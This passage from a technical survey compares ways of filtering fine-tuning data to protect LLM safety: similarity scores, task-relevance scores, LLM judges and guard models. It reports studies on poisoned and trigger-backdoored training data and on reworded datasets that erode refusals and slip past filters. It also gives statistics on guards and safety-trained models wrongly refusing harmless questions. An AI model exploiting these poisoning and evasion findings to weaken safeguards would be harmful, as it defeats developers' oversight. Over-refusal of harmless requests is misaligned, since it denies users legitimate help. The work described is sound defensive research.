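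The paper gives two versions of the score. Its text describes the similarity of each artificial prompt to the average real prompt of the same class, while its formula uses the single nearest real prompt. In the worked example above, the soup recipe scores 0.04 by the first method and 0.96 by the second, so a threshold of 0.60 would remove it only under the first.

Raising the similarity threshold makes a filter stricter if it removes examples that are not similar enough to safe data, but more lenient if it removes examples that are too similar to harmful data.

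### Ordinary lists that damage safety

All of these choices assume that an example close to safe data is itself safe. The best evidence against this assumption comes from *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025). Its embeddings come from the internal states of language models. A later section covers filtering with those states, but the paper's results concern the assumption itself.

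In the first experiment, the researchers embedded the Alpaca examples with Llama-2-7B-Chat and sorted them into 20 clusters by k-means, a method that groups points around a chosen number of averages. The clusters corresponded to different question formats. One contained requests for lists, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", answered with advice to eat well, exercise and sleep. They trained the model on 100 random examples from this cluster. For comparison, they used the 100 Alpaca examples most similar to a set of overtly harmful ones, which earlier researchers had found to be especially damaging.

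The lists did more damage than the examples closest to harmful data, by 15.7%. A cluster from Dolly, with questions such as "What are the 4 oceans on earth", also did more damage than its own comparison group, by 16.3%. All of these examples are ordinary safe answers, so a reviewer would pass them, and so would a filter that measured distance from such answers.

Hsiung and colleagues attribute the damage to the high similarity within each cluster, which they think makes the model overfit. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because earlier work had already linked list-format answers to lost safety, so the format could be responsible instead. Training on equally tight clusters in other formats would distinguish the two explanations.

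### Similarity to a model's safety training

The second experiment tested whether fine-tuning does more damage when its data resemble the examples that originally taught the model to refuse. To control those examples, Hsiung and colleagues started from a version of Llama-2-7B that had not been trained to refuse. They trained it to follow instructions, then trained it on examples drawn from a pool of 7,774 harmful prompts paired with safe responses.

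For each later fine-tuning dataset, they ranked the pool by average cosine similarity to that dataset. They trained one model on the 5,000 most similar safety examples, another on 5,000 random ones and a third on the 5,000 least similar. Before the later fine-tuning, all three gave unsafe answers to about 7% of harmful requests. The table shows the percentages afterwards.

| Fine-tuning data | Most similar safety examples | Random | Least similar |
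|---|---|---|---|
| 100 list examples from Alpaca | 74.33% | 72.67% | 71.67% |
| 100 overtly harmful examples | 67.00% | 66.67% | 69.67% |
| Alpaca | 44.67% | 41.33% | 39.67% |
| SAMSum (summaries of chats) | 39.00% | 36.67% | 35.67% |

The model whose safety examples were least similar to the new data ended up safest in three of the four rows. The gaps are small, at most 5 percentage points, and Fraser and colleagues saw larger differences between runs that varied only in their random seed. The result is more convincing because it is consistent. Hsiung and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 safety examples and with three other models, which makes 32 comparisons between the most and least similar sets. The least similar set gave the safer model in 31 of them. The largest gap was 20 points, for Google's Gemma-2-2B after training on SAMSum (88.33% against 68.33%). In some of the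 other comparisons, part of the gap existed before fine-tuning. For example, Llama-2-13B had an initial rate of 16.67% with the most similar set and 10.33% with the least similar.

A developer might reasonably use a model's safety training data as the trusted reference set, since no other data the company has were reviewed more carefully. These results suggest that keeping the examples most similar to that set could select data that weaken refusals more than average. This is an inference, because Hsiung and colleagues varied the safety data and kept the fine-tuning data the same. They propose that a provider with several models measure how similar each one's safety data are to a customer's upload, then fine-tune the model with the lowest similarity.

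### Distance from harmful prompts in audio models

The audio study tested the other half of the method, measuring how close harmless examples are to harmful ones. Its main dataset, SD-QA, has 6,083 spoken factual questions. The researchers computed each recording's cosine distance to the nearest of a set of harmful prompts, trained three models on the nearest quarter, and measured their attack success rates on 520 harmful spoken requests. They repeated this with several encoders, including each model's own. The text encoder embedded transcripts, so it received only the words, while the acoustic encoder mainly represented the speaker's voice and the recording conditions.

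| Training data | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.62% | 7.69% | 0.19% |
| Random quarter | 5.38% | 13.85% | 5.19% |
| Nearest quarter, text encoder | 87.12% | 20.19% | 9.42% |
| Nearest quarter, acoustic encoder | 34.62% | 2.88% | 23.46% |
| Nearest quarter, model's own encoder | 58.08% | 14.81% | 30.09% |
| Farthest quarter, text encoder | 3.27% | 3.27% | 5.19% |

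Closeness to harmful prompts predicted damage, but the best encoder depended on the model. For Kimi-Audio, the text encoder selected by far the most damaging recordings. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the model's own encoder selected the most damaging recordings, and the text encoder selected the least damaging of the three encoders. Audio Flamingo 3 became safer after training on the recordings that the acoustic encoder selected.

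The fairest test of a filter is to remove the nearest quarter of the data and train on the rest. With the text encoder, this gave attack success rates of 0.77% for Kimi-Audio, 2.31% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 1.73% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Training on a random three-quarters gave 32.69%, 24.62% and 10.96%. These are large improvements for a filter that doesn't involve the model, but they may not be fully reliable because the random runs were erratic (Kimi-Audio's rate was only 2.88% after training on a random half). On a second set of harmful requests, filtering helped Qwen2.5-Omni much less. Its rate rose from 3.41% before training to 17.15% with filtered data and 21.94% with random data.

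The researchers found that how close a recording was to a harmful prompt in the audio encoders had almost nothing to do with topic. The question about the polio vaccine was among the nearest, and its closest harmful prompt asked how to hack into a corporate network. In another dataset, a question about the ingredients of gochujang, a Korean chilli paste, was at a distance of 0.000 from a request for advice on insider trading. Text-to-speech programs had produced both recordings, and the encoder apparently responded to the artificial voices. All the harmful prompts came from a single program, so some of the measured closeness may just reflect similar voices.

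Background noise also had a large effect. Adding café noise to the same recordings before training cut Kimi-Audio's rate from 87.12% to 0.96%, though the researchers call this test exploratory. The words were unchanged, so they alone cannot have caused the damage.

The text encoder's matches were easier to understand. The harmless question about the 9/11 attackers was closest to a prompt about a terrorist organisation infiltrating a government agency. A filter built on this encoder would remove legitimate questions about terrorism, drugs and crime first, and a reviewer could see why. With an audio encoder, the reviewer would find a polio question among the rejected examples and be unable to tell whether it belonged there.

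### Unusual examples and harmful ones

A score based on safe references measures how unusual an example is. Harm is a separate property, which depends on what the answer helps people do or how training on it changes the model. In a set of travel questions, instructions for making a weapon are unusual and harmful, and a similarity filter should catch them easily. The only question in Basque is also unusual, but it is harmless. The filter could miss the planted hotel advice, which is harmful but reads like everything around it, and the numbered lists in Alpaca, which are among the most typical answers in that dataset.

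The two properties coincide often enough to make the method useful for some jobs. It suits a narrow dataset, such as a bank's customer questions, where almost anything far from the references is off-task and the developer loses little by removing it. It also helps find reworded copies of known harmful examples. In a broad dataset, the examples farthest from the average tend to be in rare languages, on rare subjects or in dialects that the reference set lacks. Refusals can be rare too, and a later section describes filters that flagged them as anomalies.

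A dataset may also contain nothing bad. *GradSentry* (2026), which tested filters on entirely clean data, notes that clustering methods may still force some examples into an "abnormal" group. Any filter that removes a fixed share of the data is also bound to remove good examples from a clean dataset. If a developer discards the 2% of examples farthest from the references, a clean dataset of 10,000 loses 200 good examples, which are likely to be the ones with the fewest substitutes. Having a reviewer check those 200 instead takes a few hours and avoids the loss. Grouping them by similarity and reading a few from each group is faster, since the reviewer can, for example, make a single decision about 40 questions in Basque.

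## Task-relevance scores

A developer who is training a model for one purpose can remove examples that don't help with that purpose, without deciding whether they are harmful. A task-relevance filter gives each example a task-fit score, which measures how well the example serves the intended task, and removes the lowest-scoring examples.

### Why developers remove off-task examples

Examples are usually scored for task relevance because off-task examples use up training time and can make the model worse at its task. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) scored about 270,000 general instruction examples for their fit to each of three tests, kept the best 5% for each test and trained three open models on them. Training on the 5% gave a better result than training on the full dataset in five of the nine combinations of model and test. For example, Mistral-7B's score on TyDiQA, which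 has questions in nine languages, was 60.3 with the selected examples and 57.7 with the full dataset. The full dataset gave a better result in the other four combinations.

The other reason is safety. Anyone writing a list of forbidden subjects has to anticipate every kind of harm, whereas a filter that keeps only banking questions excludes weapons, bullying and hacking without anyone having to list them. The narrower the declared task, the more unwanted content the filter excludes. It is of little use for a general assistant, whose task excludes almost nothing.

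Task fit and harm are separate properties. The table gives examples from a dataset for a bank's assistant.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| On-task | How to report a lost card, answered with the steps in the app | How to get a refund for a purchase the customer really made, answered with a false story to tell the bank |
| Off-task | A recipe for lentil soup; a refusal to explain how to build a bomb | A cruel message to send to a classmate |

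A task filter can remove only the examples in the bottom row. Removing the cruel message improves safety, and removing the soup recipe does the bank no harm, but removing the refusal may make the model less safe. The filter keeps the false story because it concerns refunds, which are part of the bank's business.

### Similarity to the task

The simplest task-fit score compares embeddings. The developer collects some sample questions with good answers, usually tens to hundreds, and scores each new example by its closest match:

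similarity score(x) = the largest of cos(x, q₁), cos(x, q₂), …, cos(x, qₘ)

Here q₁ to qₘ are the embeddings of the m samples. The formula is the neighbour score from the previous section with k = 1 and the task samples as the reference set. A written description of the task can replace the samples. The score is then the cosine similarity between the example and the description. However, a description such as "helps customers with personal banking" does not read like a prompt and answer, so even good examples may score low. Samples also cover the task's variety better than one sentence can.

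The embeddings can come from a text encoder or from the internal states of the model the developer plans to train. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the second approach called RDS+. It averages the model's last-layer states across the whole example, with weights that depend on each word's position.

### Likelihood under two models

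A task model, trained on text from the task, should find on-task examples more probable than a general model does. The score is the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, divided by length:

likelihood score(x) = [log p_task(x) − log p_general(x)] / number of tokens in x

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes. Suppose the task model gives an answer about lost cards an average log-likelihood of -1.4 per token and the general model gives it -2.3. The score is the difference, 0.9, which means that the task model assigns each token about 2.5 times the probability that the general model does, on average. For the soup recipe, the averages might be -3.2 and -2.1, for a score of -1.1.

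The score subtracts the general model's value because some text is easy to predict whatever its subject. If the score used only the task model, a stock phrase such as "Thank you for your question" would seem highly relevant to the task.

The closest method in Xia and colleagues' comparison was DSIR, which replaces the two models with counts of short word sequences. It did worse than random selection on all three tests, scoring 44.5 on TyDiQA against 52.7 for random selection. Xia and colleagues had only nine sample questions for TyDiQA, one per language, which is very little text for estimating word frequencies. Neither they nor Ivison and colleagues tried the version with two full models, so its accuracy on instruction data is less certain than the other scores' accuracy.

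### Agreement between gradients

A model's loss on an example measures how improbable it finds the correct answer. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. For one small training step on example x, the effect on a target-task example q is approximately:

change in loss on q ≈ −η × [gradient of x · gradient of q]

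The dot product is the one in the cosine similarity formula, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Suppose a model has two weights, η is 0.01 and the gradient of q is (3, 1). Training on an example with gradient (2, −1) changes the loss on q by −0.01 × (6 − 1), or −0.05, so the model improves at the task. An example with gradient (−1, 2) changes it by +0.01, so the model gets slightly worse.

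Xia and colleagues turned this approximation into a practical score called LESS. They first train the model briefly on a random 5% of the data, four times over, and save a copy after each pass. For each saved copy they compute the gradients of the sample questions and of every candidate example, then add up the agreement:

LESS score(x, q) = η₁ cos(u₁(x), g₁(q)) + … + η₄ cos(u₄(x), g₄(q))

In this formula, g is the gradient of q, and u is the gradient of x after Adam, the usual training algorithm, adjusts it. The score uses cosine similarity because short answers tend to have larger gradients. With the plain dot product, the filter favoured short answers and the trained models were markedly worse.

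A model has billions of weights, so Xia and colleagues compute gradients for a small set of added weights and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. Even so, computing the gradients for 270,000 examples took 48 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The developer can reuse these gradients for a new task, and scoring then takes less than a minute. The developer can also use a smaller model to score examples for a larger one.

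### A judge that decides whether the pair serves the task

To use a language-model judge, the developer describes the task in a prompt, adds one training example and asks whether to keep it. This method doesn't require sample questions. The next section covers how developers prompt judges in general.

A judge can assess what an example does as well as what it is about. A short biography of Euler contains many mathematical words but does not solve a problem, so it is off-task for a maths tutor even though it might pass a similarity check. The judge prompt in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* instructs the judge to evaluate the activity that the pair demonstrates, not "merely the presence of mathematical words, equations, or questions".

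### How well the scores predict usefulness

Ivison and colleagues tested most of these scores by choosing 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks and training Llama 2 7B on them. They chose first from 200,000 candidates and then from 5.8 million. The table shows the average result over the seven tasks, where higher is better.

| Selection method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
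| Text encoder (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Text encoder (NV-Embed-v2) | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Model's internal states (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 44.2 | Not run |
| Highest loss under one model | 34.2 | 30.4 |

The internal states gave the best average both times. LESS required too much computation for the larger pool because it would have had to compute gradients over 5.8 million examples three times. The last row shows how badly a single model's likelihood can work when nothing relates it to the task. Apart from the random baselines, each result comes from one run, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

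Choosing the best 10,000 examples is different from removing the worst ones, which is what a filter does. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a filter in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They sorted the candidates into ten groups by distance from the task samples and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. With LESS distances, the loss on the task samples rose steadily from the nearest group to the farthest. Distances based on a text encoder or internal states predicted little about the loss. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the group farthest by internal states produced the lowest loss, so a filter that removed it would have discarded the most helpful data.

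However, low loss did not guarantee good answers. On four of the five tasks, the nearest group according to the text encoder produced a better test score than the nearest group according to LESS, despite a much higher loss. The ranking of methods also changed when Nayak and colleagues used another pool of candidates. Random subsets often did as well as selected ones, especially when the subsets were large.

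Part of the disagreement comes from how each score measures similarity. Given a sample question in Bengali, the similarity methods in Xia and colleagues' comparison chose other Bengali examples, including one on detecting hate speech. LESS chose an English example that, like the Bengali question, required the model to find an answer in a passage. However, *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LESS overfits to the task samples, and *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) criticises gradient rankings, such as those LESS produces, for changing when an example is reworded. Both papers propose rival methods, so their criticisms may be biased.

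These results justify removing examples that are plainly unrelated to the task. They give little support for a strict threshold, because low-scoring examples are often still useful.

### Poisoned examples that fit the task

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea) tested whether a judge that checks task fit would find poisoned examples. The test mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary maths examples. The poisoned examples were meant to make the trained model reveal questions that other people had contributed to the dataset.

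The judge had to remove any pair that clearly failed one of five requirements: the pair had to serve the task of solving maths or coding problems, its answer had to address the request, and it had to be free of harmful content, leaked private information and attempts to get around safeguards. For comparison, Furukawa and Oprea ran anomaly detectors. The best was CVDD, which learns what normal text in a dataset looks like and flags whatever differs from it.

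| Filter | True positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, prompt and answer | 4.1% | 1.7% | 0.024 |
| CVDD, answer only | 38.8% | 36.9% | 0.378 |
| CVDD, prompt and answer | 14.3% | 13.6% | 0.139 |
| CVDD, prompt only | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The judge found about 4 of the 100 poisoned examples and, based on its precision, also removed roughly 230 good ones. Poisoned examples made up 1.9% of the dataset, so removing the same number at random would have done about as well. CVDD did far better but still missed most of the poisoned examples. Furukawa and Oprea also gave it an advantage by setting it to flag 2% of the examples, about the share they knew to be poisoned. A developer would not know that share.

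This result comes from one judge prompt on one dataset. The judge gave a single verdict on all five requirements, so the result does not show how task fit would have performed alone. But the task requirement alone would probably not have caught more examples, because adding requirements can only increase removals.

The poisoned examples passed because they looked like ordinary maths data, being on topic, well written and free of harmful content. The attacker in this test needed to know only the dataset's subject, and contributors generally know what a dataset is for. Checking examples against a declared task therefore catches careless contributions more reliably than hostile ones.

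The other three scores have the same gap. Similarity depends on subject and style, and the likelihood difference depends on wording. The gradient score comes closest to measuring what an example does to the model, but it covers only the effect on the target task. If an example improved the model's maths but also weakened its refusals, the score would not reflect the second effect. Xia and colleagues suggest replacing the task loss with a measure of toxicity or harmfulness, which would turn LESS into a safety filter. The scores are even more limited when an attacker poisons the whole task, as a later section explains.

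### What task data do to refusals

Even if a task filter works perfectly and leaves only harmless, on-task examples, the trained model may stop refusing some requests it previously refused. Two studies disagree about how likely this is.

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, trained Llama-2 7B Chat on seven datasets with definite answers, such as school maths, multiple-choice questions and sentence completion. When they used each dataset's usual prompt format, the trained model complied with none of the requests in the Harmful Instructions test, the same as before training. On a second test, the attack success rate fell below the original 19%. By contrast, Qi and colleagues had found that the same model became less safe after training on Alpaca and Dolly, though they tested it with different harmful requests. Eiras and colleagues concluded that ordinary users who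 trained a model on such a task were unlikely to make it harmful by accident.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who also built the DataShield filter described earlier, disagree in *DataRx*. They trained three newer models on seven tasks, three of which Eiras and colleagues had also used, and measured attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests. After training, the average rates were 20.24% for Llama 3, 19.06% for Qwen2.5 and 78.75% for Mistral. Before training, Mistral already had a rate of 65.5% on one of the three sets, compared with 12.75% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Qwen2.5. Rates also varied by task. Llama 3's was 30.96% after training on the GSM8K maths problems and 13.96% after training on translation.

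The learning rate explains part of the disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues raised it tenfold, safety fell much further on most tasks while accuracy generally rose, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy would tend to choose the more damaging setting. Zhang and colleagues argue that the earlier study used a cautious learning rate and a model with unusually strong safety training. If so, a narrow task does not protect safety by itself, and the result depends on the model and how the developer trains it.

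Eiras and colleagues also tested versions of their datasets that an attacker had reworded. For six of the seven datasets, the worst version raised the attack success rate on Harmful Instructions by at least 25 percentage points. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.61% of the examples in any version. A relevance filter would probably have kept the examples too, since the underlying questions still belonged to the task. The researchers think checking the structure of the prompts could detect this rewording.

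None of these studies isolates the effect of a task-fit filter on safety. Xia, Ivison, Nayak and their colleagues measured the usefulness of models trained on data filtered by task fit, while the two safety studies measured refusals without using such a filter. A direct test would train one model on a mixed dataset, a second on only its on-task examples, and a third, as a control, on a random subset the same size as the on-task part, then compare how often each complied with harmful requests.

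### Repairing safety with added examples

Both safety studies found that a small number of safety examples, usually harmful requests paired with refusals, can restore much of the safety that training removes, but they differ on how to prepare these examples.

Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite safety examples in the format of the task, so that a refusal in a multiple-choice dataset would look like a multiple-choice item. When rewritten examples made up 1% of the data, the attack success rate after training on the reworded datasets was below 5% in most cases. With ordinary safety examples, it stayed above 40% in the hardest case, even when they made up half the data. Task accuracy fell only slightly with the rewritten examples. Models trained on them refused more harmless questions, such as "How do I shoot a photo?", than models trained on other safety data, but fewer than the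 original model, which refused 78%.

DataRx instead selects from existing safety datasets. It starts with 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers to harmful requests and averages the model's internal states for each group. An example's refusal score R is its cosine similarity to the average refusal minus its similarity to the average compliant answer, averaged over all the model's layers. DataRx then has the model answer each harmful prompt p itself and computes:

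adaptation score = R(p, safe answer) − R(p, model's own answer)

A high score means the model does not yet refuse an example's prompt and the example would teach it to. An example scores close to zero if it repeats a refusal the model already gives. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the seven tasks, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. BeaverTails and Aegis are publicly available safety datasets.

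| Training data | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 20.24% | 19.06% | 78.75% |
| Task + random BeaverTails | 59.23% | 50.08% | 88.31% |
| Task + BeaverTails chosen by DataRx | 13.70% | 12.29% | 62.43% |
| Task + random Aegis | 7.50% | 13.77% | 37.77% |
| Task + Aegis chosen by DataRx | 4.31% | 4.64% | 29.96% |

Random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe. The dataset contains safe answers but also harmful ones, such as advice on slipping an insect into a friend's food, which Llama 3 would have refused to give. DataRx considers only refusals of harmful requests, so some of its advantage over random selection comes from leaving out harmful answers. Another method, which picked refusals evenly across types of harm without using the adaptation score, brought Llama 3's rate to 27.89%. DataRx lowered it further, to 13.70%, and the adaptation score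 seems to account for the difference. With Aegis, the same two methods gave 6.04% and 4.31%, so the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice between these two methods.

Adding more safety data did not always make models safer. When Zhang and colleagues varied the share of safety data in GSM8K training, larger shares of random BeaverTails examples made the models less safe. A few Aegis examples cut the attack success rate sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again. When safety improved, the models generally also refused more harmless requests.

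### When relevance filters remove refusals

These repairs depend on examples that a strict relevance filter is likely to remove. In a maths dataset, a refusal to explain how to build a bomb is unlike any of the sample questions, has a low probability under a maths model, and doesn't obviously help lower the loss on maths problems. A judge may also reject it. Furukawa and Oprea's prompt includes an instruction to remove any pair that does not match the task, "even if the response is safe and responsive".

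The DataRx tests used 7,168 GSM8K problems, so one safety example per hundred comes to about 72. With 72 examples chosen from Aegis, Llama 3's attack success rate after training was 0.91%, compared with 30.96% without them. A filter that removed the least relevant 1% of the combined dataset could delete nearly all of these examples. The loss would probably be hard to detect from the model's maths score, because Zhang and colleagues found that adding safety data rarely changed task accuracy by more than about two points. No study here tested such a filter, but these results suggest that it would make the model much less safe.

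The easiest precaution is to run the task filter first and add the safety examples afterwards. If the dataset already contains refusals, as a customer's upload may, the developer can set them aside before filtering or include some refusals among the sample questions. Rewriting refusals in the task's format, as Eiras and colleagues did, should also raise their similarity scores. If a judge does the scoring, the wording of its question matters. A judge asked "Is this pair about banking?" excludes the bomb refusal, while a judge asked "Is this how a good banking assistant should answer this prompt?" would keep it, along with a polite reply that the assistant cannot help with soup.

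Safety examples that bypass the task filter still need a check for harm. Randomly selected BeaverTails examples, mixed in at one per hundred, nearly tripled Llama 3's attack success rate.

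## Language-model judges and guard models

BeaverTails, one of the safety datasets in the DataRx tests, contains both safe replies and harmful advice on similar subjects. Word lists and similarity scores often cannot separate the two, but a language model that takes the whole example as input is more likely to. Developers use guard models, which come with fixed categories of harm, and language-model judges, which are general models prompted with the developer's own criteria.

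### A question about paracetamol

A training example can be good even when its subject is sensitive. Suppose a prompt asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day. The answer gives the usual limit of 4 grams, or eight 500-milligram tablets, with doses at least four hours apart, and advises anyone who has taken more to get medical help at once.

A guard model's output has a fixed form. The moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* returns one overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. For the paracetamol example, it should return no flag, perhaps with a slightly raised score for self-harm. A developer who disagrees with a result can change the score threshold but not the model's definition of self-harm.

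A judge's criteria are easier to change. The developer might write this prompt and attach the example:

> Decide whether to use this example to train a general assistant. Remove it if the answer would help someone hurt themselves or another person, or commit a crime. Keep ordinary information about medicine, law and history, even if the subject is sensitive. Keep refusals. Consider the answer together with the prompt. Reply KEEP or REMOVE, then give your reason in one sentence.

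A sound verdict would be "KEEP. The answer gives the standard limit and directs anyone who has exceeded it to medical help." The stated reason helps the developer correct mistakes. For example, if the verdict were "REMOVE. The example mentions an overdose", the developer would know which criterion to reword.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation*, an early account of this method, claimed that the method cut the time needed to develop and customise a content policy from months to hours. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a recent version, in which the judge receives policy text and cites the definition that a response violates. Its best configuration had an average accuracy of 0.87 across several safety benchmarks, about 10% better than LlamaGuard 4, a widely used guard model. The benchmarks did not consist of training data, so accuracy on a training dataset may differ.

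Being able to rewrite the criteria matters most in specialised fields. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which tests guard models against domain-specific safety policies, found that their recall varied widely in law. A developer building a legal assistant therefore can't rely on how well a guard performs on everyday conversation.

### A judge that removed most of the data

A badly designed judge can be worse than none. In *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Choi, Du and Li (2024) tested a very simple judge as a baseline for their own filter, SAFT, which the next section explains. They built datasets of 3,000 BeaverTails examples, of which 10% to 30% were harmful. They prompted the judge with "Is the following data sample harmful to use for fine-tuning?" for each example, told it to reply only with yes or no, and removed every example that got a yes.

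With Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, the judge removed most of the dataset, and Choi and colleagues reported no result because training on the remainder would have been "meaningless". With Llama-2-7B, enough data remained, but the filter barely helped. When 30% of the examples were harmful, 40.9% of the trained model's responses were harmful without filtering and 40.5% with it. Removing examples at random gave 37.5%, though this comparison is imperfect because the random baseline removed as many examples as SAFT did, which may differ from the number the judge removed. But Choi and colleagues also found that the judge did worse than chance at separating harmful examples from benign ones, which for a yes-or-no verdict means that it removed a larger share of the benign examples than of the harmful ones.

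Both models were small and are now old, and the question would be hard for any model. It contains no definition of harm, no instruction to keep refusals and no option for uncertain cases. It also concerns the effect of training on an example, which a model cannot always judge from the text. Even perfect labels would have had limited value here. When the researchers trained Llama-2 only on the examples that BeaverTails labels benign, 32.0% of its responses were still harmful.

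### Choosing the input and the output

Like a similarity filter, a judge needs both the prompt and the answer. Stating the maximum dose of paracetamol is a suitable reply to a parent with a headache, but a bad one to someone who has just said they want to hurt themselves. Training examples already contain both parts, so leaving one out saves only computation.

Some systems for live chatbots check every prompt and only some of the answers. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests this arrangement with a guard that returns a probability of harm. The arrangement makes sense there because blocking a prompt prevents the answer. In a dataset, the answer already exists, and a harmful one can follow a harmless prompt, such as a request for a message to a classmate. A developer who reviews only the answers to suspicious prompts would miss that answer.

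A probability is more useful than a yes or no because the developer can choose the threshold. With a general model, one way to get a score is to compare the probabilities of the two possible replies:

score(x) = p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" a probability of 0.60, the score is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. A developer whose judge answers "yes" to nearly everything, as Vicuna apparently did, could raise the threshold until the judge removes an acceptable share of a clean calibration set. This would make the filter useful only if harmful examples generally scored higher than good ones. The developer can also use two thresholds, for example keeping everything below 0.2, removing everything above 0.9 and sending the rest to a reviewer. The *Jev* paper compares similar tiered rules with a single threshold.

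Another option is to get several verdicts on each example and follow the majority. If each verdict is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But the errors are rarely independent. A model that mistakes the paracetamol answer for encouragement to overdose will probably make the same mistake again, so using different models or differently worded criteria should help more than repetition. *CourtGuard* scored higher than voting among several models and needed less computation, so clear criteria may help more than extra votes.

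### A first pass over the whole dataset

A judge that receives one example at a time cannot detect a pattern across examples, such as the same hotel chain being mentioned in every answer about a lighthouse. Before scoring individual examples, a developer can give a language model a large sample and ask it to list recurring names, opinions and instructions that seem out of place. A person checks the list, then adds anything suspicious to the judge's criteria or searches the dataset for it directly.

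The sample has to be large enough to contain the pattern more than once. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples contain the hotel advice. A random sample of 200 will contain two on average, but has only about a 60% chance of containing at least two. A sample of 1,000 will contain about ten. If the sample is too long for one prompt, the developer can split it into batches and have the model compare its notes on each, although a theme that appears only once per batch may be missing from the notes.

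### The cost of a million examples

The price of using a judge through a paid service is:

cost = examples × votes × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose the criteria and one example come to 800 tokens, and the service charges $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens. Judging a million examples with one-word verdicts of about 5 tokens costs $820. Adding a 50-token reason to each verdict raises the total to about $1,000, and collecting three such votes per example raises it to about $3,000. Most of the cost is input, so shortening the criteria can save more than dropping the reasons.

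OpenAI's moderation model is free but rate-limited. A developer can also run an open guard model on rented hardware. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how long this would take. Computing token probabilities for about 8,000 short maths examples took 52 seconds, using 7-billion-parameter models on four H200 graphics processors. At that rate, a million examples would take about 1 hour and 50 minutes. A guard model of the same size that outputs a single label should take about as long, and longer examples would take more time.

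To save money, a developer can run the guard on everything and the judge only on uncertain cases. If 3% of the examples are uncertain, the $1,000 bill falls to about $30. However, harmful examples that the guard confidently passes will then never reach the judge.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

XSTest is a common test for false alarms. It contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, along with harmful ones for comparison. A low flag rate on the harmless prompts doesn't by itself show that a filter is safe to use on medical or legal data, because the filter may flag few harmful prompts too.

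*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) shows the trade-off in Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3. The researchers measured its recall on 105 harmful requests that a language model had answered and on 24 outside benchmarks. They then retrained it in several ways, averaging the results over three runs.

| Version of Llama Guard 3 | Recall, answered requests | Mean recall, 24 benchmarks | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
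|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 30.2% | 1.6% |
| Retrained on sets of harmful prompts | 99.0% | 58.8% | 36.3% |
| Same, with harmless prompts added | 90.5% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Same, with further prompts and a limit on drift from the original | 90.2% | 47.5% | 13.3% |

The original guard had a false positive rate of only 1.6%, but it missed about 70% of the harmful material on the outside benchmarks. After retraining, the guard caught much more of it but also produced many false alarms. If the last version had the same false positive rate on 10,000 good pharmacy questions as on XSTest, the developer would lose 1,330 of them.

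Ordinary harmless prompts do not reveal this problem. The version retrained only on harmful prompts flagged 1.0% of directly worded harmless prompts but 38.3% of indirectly worded ones. A developer should therefore include sensitive and indirectly worded questions in the calibration set, especially if the finished assistant will receive them.

These tests used prompts without answers, and an answer can make the harm easier to identify. The HelpSteer test of OpenAI's moderation tool and Furukawa and Oprea's test of a judge used actual fine-tuning data, but their results were no more reassuring.

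### What fine-tuning services check

Companies that fine-tune models for customers apply such filters to the data their customers upload. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks before and after training for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Before training, Microsoft screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity level, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories it detected and does not charge for the job. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and blocks its deployment if the rate of harmful responses in those categories is too high. Customers cannot change the thresholds. The categories also leave gaps. For example, a plan for stealing a parcel from a porch does not clearly belong to any of them.

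OpenAI announced in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* (2023) that it passed customers' fine-tuning data through its moderation tool and a second system powered by GPT-4. A more recent version of its fine-tuning guide focuses on testing the finished model. OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, threats, propaganda and sensitive data, and blocks deployment if too many responses in any category fail. It then tells the customer which categories failed.

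Testing the finished model can reveal damage from examples that looked harmless, which no check of the text alone would find. Testing is much less effective when the harmful behavior depends on a trigger in the prompt. The poisoned model in the Qi study seemed almost safe until the researchers added the trigger to the test prompts, and a provider would not know which trigger to add.

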